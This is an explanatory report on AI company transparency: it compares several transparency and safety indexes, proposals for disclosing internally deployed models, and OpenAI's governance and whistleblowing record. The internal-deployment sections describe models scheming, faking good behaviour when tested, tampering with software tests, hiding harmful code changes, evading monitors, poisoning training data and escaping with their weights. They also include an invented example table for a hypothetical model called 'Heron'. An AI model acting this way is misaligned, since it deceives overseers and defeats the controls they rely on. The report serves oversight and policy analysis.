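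Companies increasingly explain why they withhold information. Anthropic gave the same answer for 27 indicators, that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected its competitive position. Google gave more specific reasons, arguing for example that the amount of computing power used in training, combined with other details, could help competitors or "bad actors" work out its methods. That is plausible for computing power, where the same details can be both a trade secret and dangerous to release, but it is less convincing as a general defence of silence about security. Both companies earned the point for describing how they protect their models' weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues think a company can publish such a description with little or no loss of security.

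Eight of the 13 companies earned that point. An earlier study that the index team cites looked at 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their model weights. It found that 11 had published nothing about doing so by the end of 2024. The two groups of companies differ, but some companies in the index made new disclosures because the team asked.

### Why the average fell in 2025

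Changes to the list of companies account for 11 points of the 17-point fall. The average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by only six points, from 55.3 to 49.2. The five companies that left had averaged about 63, and they included the top scorer in 2024, the partnership behind the coding model StarCoder. The four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

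The six-point figure understates the decline at most companies, because IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16. The other seven companies all scored lower, and their average fell from 54 to about 39. Mistral, a French developer, dropped from 55 to 18, Meta from 60 to 31, and OpenAI from 49 to 35.

Harder questions explain some of this. The team wrote 55 new indicators for 2025, adapted 36 from old ones and kept nine unchanged. A company could once earn a point for a vague list of what its model could do, such as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development. A few changes made points easier to get. For example, a company that rents its computers can earn the energy point by saying it doesn't have the figure and naming the supplier that does. To measure the overall effect of the changes, someone would have to score the 2025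 models on the old indicators as well.

Still, some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously published. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data and the carbon figures it had first released a year earlier. Meta listed the kinds of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2 but published no such list for Llama 4.

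Mistral's drop is harder to interpret. Its flagship model went from having public weights in 2024 to not having them in 2025. Mistral also left the team to write its report, and such reports score about half as high as those companies write themselves. Meta wrote its own report in both years, so its drop is better evidence of growing secrecy.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) judges how good a company's policies are as well as whether it publishes them. A score for transparency alone can reward a company for publishing a bad policy. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and the summer 2026 edition of its index covers nine companies. Staff gathered evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information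 sharing. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) replied.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3). OpenAI got 2.28, which is listed as a C in one place in the report and a C+ in another, and Google DeepMind got a C (2.01). Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F.

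The experts could weigh the indicators within an area however they liked, which let them discount a policy that looks good only on paper. Because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, readers can't see how far they disagreed. The Stanford team's method leaves less room for judgement, and outsiders can trace each point to a published answer.

The grades for information sharing were higher than for most other areas. Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and Meta a D+. The other five got a D or D-. But only part of this grade concerns what a company publishes about its models. Five of the ten indicators record whether it joined voluntary schemes, answered the institute's survey or endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe. Another covers its stance on AI regulation.

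Two indicators cover system prompts, which are the instructions a company gives its model before the user types anything, and behaviour specifications, which describe how the company wants the model to act. Anthropic publishes both, but its published prompts cover only its website and apps and omit the descriptions of the model's tools. OpenAI publishes a specification of about 28,000 words but no prompts. xAI began publishing prompts after two unauthorised changes to them in 2025, one of which led its chatbot to make racially charged statements. The other six companies publish neither, though Meta has promised a specification.

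Google DeepMind therefore got a B- without publishing either document, while xAI got a D despite publishing its prompts. The voluntary schemes help explain the difference. Google reported on its safety practices to a G7 process, signed the EU's full code of practice and answered the survey. xAI made no G7 report, signed one chapter of the code and did not answer the survey. Those are reasonable things to grade, but for a reader interested only in published documents, the institute's evidence sheets are a better source than the letter grade.

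The survey also produced information that no public document contained. OpenAI answered that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents. It also said that outsiders finished testing a model only after the company had been using it broadly for a period internally. Companies also answered questions on whistleblowing, and the experts found that several had policies that were better than their track records.

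### What companies publish about effects after release

The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers what companies publish once their models are in use. The Partnership is a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups. Its staff reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 organisations to see whether the organisations shared usage data and user feedback, supported research on social effects, and reported incidents and policy violations.

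The headline results compare a group of leaders with all other companies instead of ranking each company. The leaders had made "significant" progress on usage data but only "moderate" progress on reporting incidents, where the rest had made "limited" progress. The public now has more information than ever on how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Child sexual abuse material is a partial exception because companies report it.

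The Partnership's praise for usage data is compatible with the 25% that companies averaged for it in the transparency index, because the Partnership measures improvement and the index measures how much companies disclose. A few companies also account for most of the progress. Anthropic, for example, has published an analysis of a million conversations with Claude and scored 60% on this subject, while six companies scored zero.

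The Partnership on AI also warns that, under recent laws and voluntary commitments, companies increasingly share information privately. If that continues, scores based on public documents could fall even while companies tell governments more. The scores would still accurately reflect what voters can learn, but would be a poor measure of how much companies disclose overall.

### Where the rankings disagree

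Eight companies appear in both the transparency index and the AI Safety Index. The third column below shows each company's points from the transparency index's ten indicators covering risks and the safeguards built into the model.

| Company | Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) | Risks and safeguards (out of 10) | AI Safety Index, 2026 (out of 4.3) | Information-sharing grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
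| Anthropic | 46 | 7 | 2.66 | B+ |
| Google | 41 | 3 | 2.01 | B- |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 | 2.28 | B- |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | 0.47 | D- |
| Meta | 31 | 1 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | 0.87 | D |
| Mistral | 18 | 1 | 0.33 | D- |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0.65 | D |

The overall rankings for transparency and safety are fairly similar, with Anthropic first in both. The biggest difference is DeepSeek, which comes fourth of the eight for transparency and seventh for safety. It earned many of its transparency points by describing its model's design and the computing power behind it, but this didn't raise its safety grade, and it has no published safety framework. OpenAI ranks below Google for transparency but above it for safety, because it published less overall but more than twice as much on risks and safeguards.

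Timing also affects the scores. The transparency scores cover models that were flagships in May 2025, while the institute collected evidence for the AI Safety Index until June 2026. Between those dates, Meta published a fuller safety framework, which helped it rise from sixth to fourth in the index.

The AI Safety Index leaves out IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs because it concentrates on companies with the most capable models. This makes the two indexes look more contradictory than they are. Anthropic is at the top of the Safety Index and IBM is at the top of the other, but the Safety Index didn't compare Anthropic with IBM.

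Mistral's case shows why promises should not substitute for disclosure. It signed the EU's code and the Seoul commitments, and the Future of Life Institute counts both signatures in its favour. But by June 2026, neither Mistral nor Z.ai had published the safety framework it had promised.

### Late, missing and thinner documents

An annual score also gives little weight to timing. Stanford HAI reports that Google published the model card (its name for a system card) and technical report for Gemini 2.5 after a significant delay. British lawmakers questioned the company about its public commitments to release such documents. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

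These gaps matter most in the first weeks after release, when customers are deciding how far to trust a model and other people are already trying to misuse it. The transparency index has an indicator for publishing risk tests at the time of release. Google missed it, though it got the equivalent point for tests of its model's abilities. A missed indicator lowers a company's score by one point out of 100, however dangerous the model is and however long readers wait for the results.

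A system card can also be published on time but disclose less than the one before it. Wan and colleagues compared what OpenAI's system cards disclosed about enforcing its usage rules. The card for GPT-4 described automated detection, human reviewers, warnings and bans. The card for o3, a 2025 model, had little on enforcement beyond a statement that the model could refuse some requests for images. Some of this information may have moved to documents that a customer reading only the system card wouldn't see, since OpenAI published nine separate reports on malicious use of its products between February 2024 and February 2026.

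By spring 2026 the leading companies were publishing fairly detailed tests of their flagship models, which then included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought OpenAI covered the broadest range of risks. One praised Anthropic's tests of whether its models could conduct AI research alone or scheme against their developers. Google's model card gave less detail. None of the nine companies had run a controlled experiment on how much its flagship helps people cause real harm, known as a human uplift trial. xAI had no results on whether its model could do AI research.

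### Importance, truth and omissions

The transparency index gives the same weight to very different facts. A company earns one point for disclosing how much water it used in training, and one point for disclosing the results of all its risk tests. IBM earned the risk point with seven scores, on subjects such as explicit content, discrimination and leaks of personal information. None is specifically about biological weapons or losing control of a model. That may be reasonable for IBM, whose model was cheap and probably can't do much in those areas, but a frontier developer could earn the same point with the same seven scores. For severe risks, the ten indicators in the table above are a better guide than the total, though even they don't measure how demanding a company's tests were.

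A point also does not show that a statement is true. Confirming IBM's $10 million figure, for instance, would require access to its accounts. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and calls this a significant limitation given the stakes. Anthropic said in the institute's survey that most of the measures in its safety framework were fully in operation. The institute gave this answer to its experts as evidence, but they could not inspect the measures.

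Omissions are even harder to detect. A company that ran ten risk tests and published only the eight reassuring ones could get the same point as a company that published all ten. As in Dye's model, readers don't know which tests the company ran. A fixed list of questions can also miss good disclosures. Wan and colleagues note that OpenAI has published much more than Anthropic about its products' effects on mental health, but OpenAI gets no credit for this because no indicator covers the topic.

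The transparency index also scores only one released model per company, so a more capable model that a company keeps for its own use doesn't affect the result.

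## Documents on models used only inside the company

Companies can use a model internally for weeks or months before publishing its system card. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available internally from February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing the model.

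### Why internal use is a separate problem

A model often runs with fewer safeguards inside the company than outside it. Kwon and Casper explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that companies accept this because the users are employees rather than strangers. Researchers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs, none of which a customer's copy can do.

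Models used inside an AI company can also do different work from those sold to customers, such as writing training code or producing training data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. A fault in a model doing this work could carry over into the next model and affect everyone who uses it, whereas a fault in a customer's chatbot mostly affects that customer.

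Competition may also lead companies to keep their best models to themselves. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers in the industry. A company whose model can do their work gains a lead, and selling the model would help rivals catch up. Stix and colleagues worry that a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could gain influence over its successors while doing the company's research. They also worry that a company could gather great power before anyone outside noticed. Both scenarios were forecasts, but the UK government's AI Security Institute has since moved closer to their view of where risks arise. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the institute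 says that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself.

Kwon and Casper looked at how the American and European laws and bills of 2025 treat internal use and found three gaps. The first is unclear coverage. For example, California and New York attach some duties to using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines the word.

Timing is another gap, because internal models can change daily while reports come at fixed intervals. A company might assess a model in January, then spend February fine-tuning it and connecting it to new tools. If it judges each change to be minor, it doesn't have to tell the regulator anything until the next quarterly summary, even if the changes together have made a much more capable system.

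Finally, regulators have little information about internal models, which don't generate the complaints, independent tests and press coverage that public products do. Even a regulator that can demand documents has to know which model to ask about.

Stix and colleagues suggest that companies write a system card before internal deployment and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. Governments might offer access to energy and better security in return. This would fix the timing, though the public wouldn't see the card. Two papers from April 2026 describe in more detail what such a document should contain.

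### Fifteen questions about internal models

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes 15 questions on capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. It counts a model as internally deployed if the company uses it for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core systems, even if customers can buy the same model. Stix and colleagues, and Kwon and Casper, count only models exclusive to the developer. The broader definition seems better for disclosure, since a public model can do as much damage as a secret one if the company lets it change training code.

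Four of the questions are about capabilities: how internal models relate to public ones, how they score on a few public benchmarks of AI research and programming, where their abilities go well beyond those of public models, and what share of the company's internal inference (the computing used to run models) goes to them. The answers would help outsiders judge how quickly AI is taking over AI research.

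Disclosures about internal models would also help rivals judge a company's progress, and a rival that saw a sudden shift of computing towards internal research might speed up its own. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling auditors and regulators about a new model family first and the public after a short delay. Companies could publish computing figures in a normalised or summary form, or give them only to regulators and outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. Benchmarks are also laborious to run well, and the best models may soon score too high for readers to learn much from the results.

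The questions on usage cover which tasks the models do and how long they typically work without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days). They also cover what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how. With this information, outsiders could estimate how far an internal error might spread before someone caught it.

A detailed answer might reveal a new way of working to competitors, but a general one, such as "coding assistance", would not. Embarrassment is harder to avoid, because a company that admits its models run for days with little supervision can expect criticism. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidential reporting can't stop a regulator from disliking what it reads. But fear of criticism is a poor reason to withhold the answer from the regulator, because this is the kind of practice the regulator most needs to know about.

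The company would describe its safety mitigations, explain how it has tried to break them, and report the models' scores on tests of misalignment and of how well people can monitor the models' reasoning. Outsiders can find weaknesses the company has missed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

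A company shouldn't publish such vulnerabilities before fixing them, partly because a misbehaving model with access to the report could use them too. Charnock and colleagues therefore separate alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves, from safeguards that catch particular violations. Describing the training rarely exposes a specific weakness, so a company can be fairly open about it. The company could publish only an outline of the safeguards and send the details to trusted assessors through the secure channels auditors already use.

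The remaining five questions are about governance: which internal uses the company prohibits, what rules and reporting channels it has for staff, which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it would respond, how it reviews its practices, and who can use the models. The answers would show how much power a few insiders hold and whether the company has thought about obvious dangers, such as a model changing its own weights.

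Charnock and colleagues see a risk that companies will avoid examining their own governance closely so that they have nothing bad to disclose. A duty to publish test results without a duty to test creates the same incentive. A company might also point to a competitor with weaker rules as an excuse for not improving its own. Public summaries and confidential reviews would make disclosing problems less embarrassing, but they would do little to stop companies from using that excuse.

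The paper recommends a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changes significantly. It recommends a separate report rather than an extra chapter in a system card, because system cards follow releases and could miss research that isn't tied to any one product. A company that can't answer everything should start with four items: the behaviours it monitors and its planned responses, the gap between internal and public capabilities, its safeguards, and the share of training-pipeline changes that experts review.

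None of this lets a reader check the answers. A company could understate a model's abilities, and nobody without access would know. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later hold a written record against them. This isn't very reassuring, because the record deters a company only if the truth is likely to come out, and internal use makes that less likely. Charnock and colleagues also recommend giving outside assessors access, which is a better safeguard.

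### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, ask for *safety cases* instead of separate answers. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. They want one for the danger that a model does harm on its own initiative, and another for the danger that an employee or contractor misuses, alters or steals it.

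Each safety case would cover means (the skills to do harm without getting caught), motive (the inclination to do it) and opportunity, which depends on permissions, monitoring and other controls. Serious harm requires all three, so strong evidence that any one is missing would be enough in principle. Delaney and colleagues still want evidence on all of them in case some of it turns out to be wrong.

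They expect arguments that a model lacks the means to cause harm to fail first, because models keep improving. Controls may also fail against a model that is better than people at finding security flaws. They think motive will therefore matter most in the long run, but it is very hard to measure because models sometimes fake good behaviour in tests. If they are right, safety cases will increasingly depend on some of the least reliable evidence.

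The standard in these documents is that internal use shouldn't add meaningfully more risk than publicly available AI systems and other tools already create. This is practical, but the acceptable level of risk can rise whenever a company releases something more dangerous, so an internal model that once failed the standard could later pass without becoming any safer.

A model would need a report if it's riskier than anything the company has released, for instance because it's more capable, has fewer safeguards or was trained in a way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If a change undermines the existing safety case, the company would update it within 14 days. Otherwise it would report quarterly. If this rule had applied to Mythos Preview from its first day of internal use, the regulator would have had a report by March 10, four weeks before the public announcement.

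Each report would include the strongest arguments against its conclusion and explain any missing evidence. The material on insiders would go to the regulator in a confidential annex, because details of staff vetting and access controls could help a spy or thief.

Suppose a company starts using an unreleased model called Heron on May 4. The part of its report on harm by the model itself might look like this, with invented figures:

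| Factor | Evidence | Company's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Heron completes 61% of a sample of the company's own engineering tasks, compared with 44% for its best public model. It hid a harmful change in ordinary code in 9 of 100 attempts. | Heron could do covert harm, so the safety case doesn't rely on a lack of means. |
| Motive | Testers gave Heron 1,000 staged chances to misbehave unobserved. It took two, tampering with a software test both times. It appeared to recognise 300 of the situations as tests. | Heron probably has no inclination to cause serious harm. |
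| Opportunity | Heron can edit code but can't start training runs. An expert reviews every change to training code. Monitors caught 184 of 200 deliberate attempts to get around the controls. | Review and monitoring together make serious undetected harm unlikely. |
| Strongest counterargument | The monitors missed 8% of the attempts, and Heron may have recognised more tests than it revealed. | The company will repeat the tests with more realistic tasks by July. |

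A regulator can use the table to challenge the company's claims. Good behaviour in the 300 situations that Heron recognised is weak evidence of how it acts when it believes nobody is watching, so the argument about motive can rely on at most the other 700. The regulator might also ask whether the expert reviewers would have caught the 16 attempts that the monitors missed.

On June 1, the company lets Heron start training runs. This gives Heron more opportunity to do harm, so the company must send the regulator an update by June 15, even though the model hasn't changed. The confidential annex might report that 340 people can use Heron, 25 can use a helpful-only version and six can copy its weights. The public summary could describe only the safeguards on access.

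### What companies have published

Anthropic's reports come closest to this template, partly because Delaney and colleagues based many of their recommendations on them. In February 2026, Anthropic published its first Risk Report under the third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The report is about 100 pages long and covers what the models can do and how the company limits the danger. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately trained some models to be misaligned to check whether its monitoring would catch them. Anthropic also admitted that its security wasn't yet good enough to stop sophisticated insiders. The company blacked out one whole appendix, including the title, so readers can't tell what it concerns.

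Anthropic published this report on the day that internal use of Mythos Preview began. Commenters in a forum thread, *joanv's shortform*, discussed whether the company had chosen the date to keep the model out of the report. One replied that Anthropic could have avoided any ambiguity by starting internal use a day later if that had been its aim. The dates alone don't establish a motive, but they show how easily a report with a fixed date can miss an important new model.

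In April, Anthropic published a separate risk report on Mythos Preview. It considers six ways the model could cause harm from inside the company, including deliberately doing poor safety research, planting weaknesses in code, poisoning the training data of later models, and escaping with its own weights. The report also discloses that Anthropic had accidentally trained the model against its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. Such training could teach a model to hide its thinking. The company said it was unsure how much this had affected the final model.

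Anthropic carried out a new 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview before allowing its wider internal use as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights Anthropic's admission that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Long tasks involving networked systems were hard to test in a day. A report written just before internal use would have missed these findings, which is a strong argument for updating such reports often.

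Anthropic's August report included an unreleased model identified only as Model 2. The commentator thezvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose this kind of capability gap. But Anthropic's report covered events only up to July 15, a month before publication, which thezvi considers a long delay at the current pace of development.

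When Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It cited the August report and greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. A company that raises its own published risk rating is doing more than advertising, but outsiders can't easily tell how much extra risk the change in wording represents.

OpenAI spreads its information across several policies and blog posts. Its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards for "Critical" models whether or not the company plans to release them. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. These rules had practical consequences in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical threshold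 for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. During internal use, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. These rules are general; an internal-use risk report would add what reviewers found in a particular model, what doubts they had and whether they delayed its use.

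OpenAI doesn't claim to have reached the standard that Delaney and colleagues describe. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) But it described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings hard-to-predict behaviour.

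OpenAI has been more specific about one internal model, which it trained for long-running tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. The post is useful to other developers because their tests may have the same gap. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explained its tests and monitoring of internal use, including the limits of each method.

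OpenAI's answer to the AI Safety Index survey indicates that outside testing often comes too late to affect internal use. It can still protect customers, but the decision to let staff use the model depends largely on the company's own review.

METR, an outside organisation, produced the first comparison across companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of AI agents used inside their businesses. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge. If that is correct, companies can't base their safety cases only on a lack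 of means or motive, and limiting opportunity becomes much more important.

### Items that no company appears to publish

Charnock and colleagues give published examples for many of their 15 items, but none for five of them:

- the share of internal inference that goes to models doing privileged work
- how long these models typically work without human steering
- the proportion of training-pipeline changes that a human expert reviews
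- the internal uses that the company prohibits
- roughly how many people can use the models, and how senior they are

Anthropic said its staff reported an average fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, and OpenAI said its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug a training run for new versions of Codex. Readers can tell from these statements that the models do important work, but not how much of that work people check.

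Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals on insiders also go beyond current practice. Companies would disclose, among other things, how many people can copy a model's weights or use a helpful-only version, breaches of security rules, and how many staff they have flagged as possible risks. There are good reasons to keep most of this information from the public, and Delaney and colleagues recommend giving it only to regulators. Computing shares may also be better kept private if publishing them would encourage a race.

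The missing figure on human review is harder to excuse, because stating that experts review, say, 80% of training-pipeline changes would reveal no trade secret and would hardly help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues made it one of their four priorities partly because it would take so little effort to provide, though they would consider giving a fuller version, with the number of defects found, only to regulators. A company that reviews nearly everything could gain trust by publishing the figure. If a company doesn't publish it, the figure might be embarrassing, or the company might never have worked it out.

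## Surveys, policies and testimony on how information moves inside companies

A company can disclose only what the people who approve its documents know. Whether they know about a danger depends on the staff who first notice it and on everyone who has to pass the news up to them.

### From a researcher to the board

Suppose a week before a model's release, a researcher starts to think the company tested it too gently. She tells her manager, who raises it with the safety committee. The committee advises the chief executive, who answers to the board. Companies arrange this differently, but a concern can stall at any stage.

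An employee with a concern about a model may never raise it. She might doubt her own judgement, own shares that will gain from a successful launch, or lack access to the results that would prove her right. If she does raise it, her manager may not pass it on, perhaps because of a deadline, or because the manager honestly thinks she has just lost an argument. Someone has to filter concerns, because a committee that heard every worry about every model couldn't examine any of them properly. But the person filtering often runs the project that a delay would hurt.

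A company's safety committee can judge only the models and evidence that reach it, and its advice may not be binding. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The chief executive usually strongly influences what the board hears, including whether anyone objected. Outside directors work part-time and can't run the tests themselves.

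A board that learns of a problem and acts on it can still have its decision reversed. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to remove him, lost their seats when he returned (Fortune, 2026).

Staff sometimes skip the middle stages and write directly to the board. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has said that he sent directors a memo criticising the company's security and received a formal warning from the human resources department. OpenAI later fired him, and he says the stated reason was that he had shared a document with outsiders. The company has said that raising concerns did not lead to his departure. thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, recommends Aschenbrenner's own interview for the details. This is Aschenbrenner's account of his own dismissal, but colleagues who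 heard it would probably hesitate to write to a director.

### What OpenAI's board didn't know

Most public evidence about what information reaches company boards concerns OpenAI. In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so they had almost no way to judge how well those processes worked.

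Two years later she testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI who now owns a rival. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports her saying that directors were routinely uninformed about major developments. ChatGPT's launch hadn't surprised her, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), because she was "used to the board not being very informed". McCauley testified that Altman was not forthcoming enough for the company's unusual structure to work. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* also reports that board members worried about his failure to disclose possible conflicts of interest.

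Inaccurate information about safety processes is a more serious complaint than the ChatGPT episode, because it can lead directors to believe wrongly that somebody has checked a model. The ChatGPT episode is the most famous of these complaints, but OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview, using a model related to ones it already offered to developers, and few people there expected it to become a huge product.

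Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". If she is right, one false statement in conversation could have kept a model away from the board, unless somebody checked with the lawyers. A company could guard against this with little effort by requiring its lawyers to send any exemption to the board in writing.

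Musk's lawyer made a similar allegation about the model GPT-4 Turbo and asked David Schizer, a governance expert, to assume it was true. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct. The Mendocino Voice (2026) explains that his role was to say what the alleged facts would mean, so his opinion is not evidence that the conduct occurred.

Even a senior insider can take a long time to act. Ilya Sutskever was both OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, so he didn't have to go through a manager or committee. He testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the board removed Altman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

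Lying under oath is risky, and these accounts broadly agree. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes Murati's complaint that Altman told different people opposite things, which is consistent with what the directors said about his candour. But the witnesses had compared their accounts in 2023, so their testimony is not fully independent. Toner and McCauley had lost a fight with Altman, and Murati now runs a competing company. Musk's lawyers were attacking Altman's credibility, so they had a reason to draw out the most damaging testimony. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it.

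In OpenAI's 2024 response to Toner, Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, said he was disappointed that she kept revisiting the matter. He pointed to a review in which a law firm had concluded that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety or security, or the pace of development. Toner says Altman's firing followed a pattern of behaviour rather than any one action. They could both be right, because a board can lose trust in a chief executive's word without having found a dangerous product. The law firm's finding therefore doesn't address her complaint that directors couldn't judge the safety processes.

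A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, so the verdict doesn't establish whether Murati's or Toner's account is accurate.

### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). While such agreements applied, outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee was quiet because she was satisfied or because she wanted to keep her shares.

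After the news site Vox exposed the terms, OpenAI dropped the threat to equity and released most former staff from the promise. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision but should have. Vox then found his signature on company documents that granted related powers. This doesn't prove that he knew, since chief executives sign plenty of documents they haven't read closely. Whether or not he knew, apparently no one had raised the policy with him as a problem to solve, though it had frightened staff for years.

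Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements were illegally restrictive. Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint in a letter to Altman, worrying that the agreements might be stopping staff from making legally protected reports to regulators (Grassley, 2024). OpenAI replied that its policy already protected such reports (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Whistleblowers*). Both could be right, because an employee who reads only her contract may not know that the law overrides part of it.

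In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because many of the risks they feared weren't illegal. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

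- not to make or enforce agreements that bar criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested money
- to set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let staff discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

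OpenAI responded that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its board-level safety committee (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). These partly meet the second demand, but a hotline run by the company is not a route to an independent body. The fourth demand is the hardest for any company to accept, because it lets an employee decide when the other channels have failed. It is also the only one that helps an employee if the board and the regulator both ignore her.

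The letter is good evidence that some insiders felt unable to speak, but it doesn't describe any particular hidden danger. Its signatories also aren't a representative sample. People who leave over safety are more likely to sign such a letter than people who leave for a better salary, and those who stay have jobs and shares to protect. The current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, which suggests that other employees' silence is weak evidence that they were content.

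An anonymous survey of everyone at a company would be much better evidence. The Future of Life Institute suggests a benchmark in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, but its evidence on nine companies includes no such survey. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open appeal from a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, warns that many AI staff don't know or don't trust their employer's reporting system. That is plausible, but AIWI campaigns on the issue and hears mostly from people with a reason to seek help.

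### What companies promise staff who speak up

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, before any other frontier developer. The current version, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), separates safety concerns from misconduct such as fraud or harassment. Staff can report either to the Compliance team, or anonymously through a hotline called the Integrity Line. Compliance discusses a safety concern with experts and may pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board.

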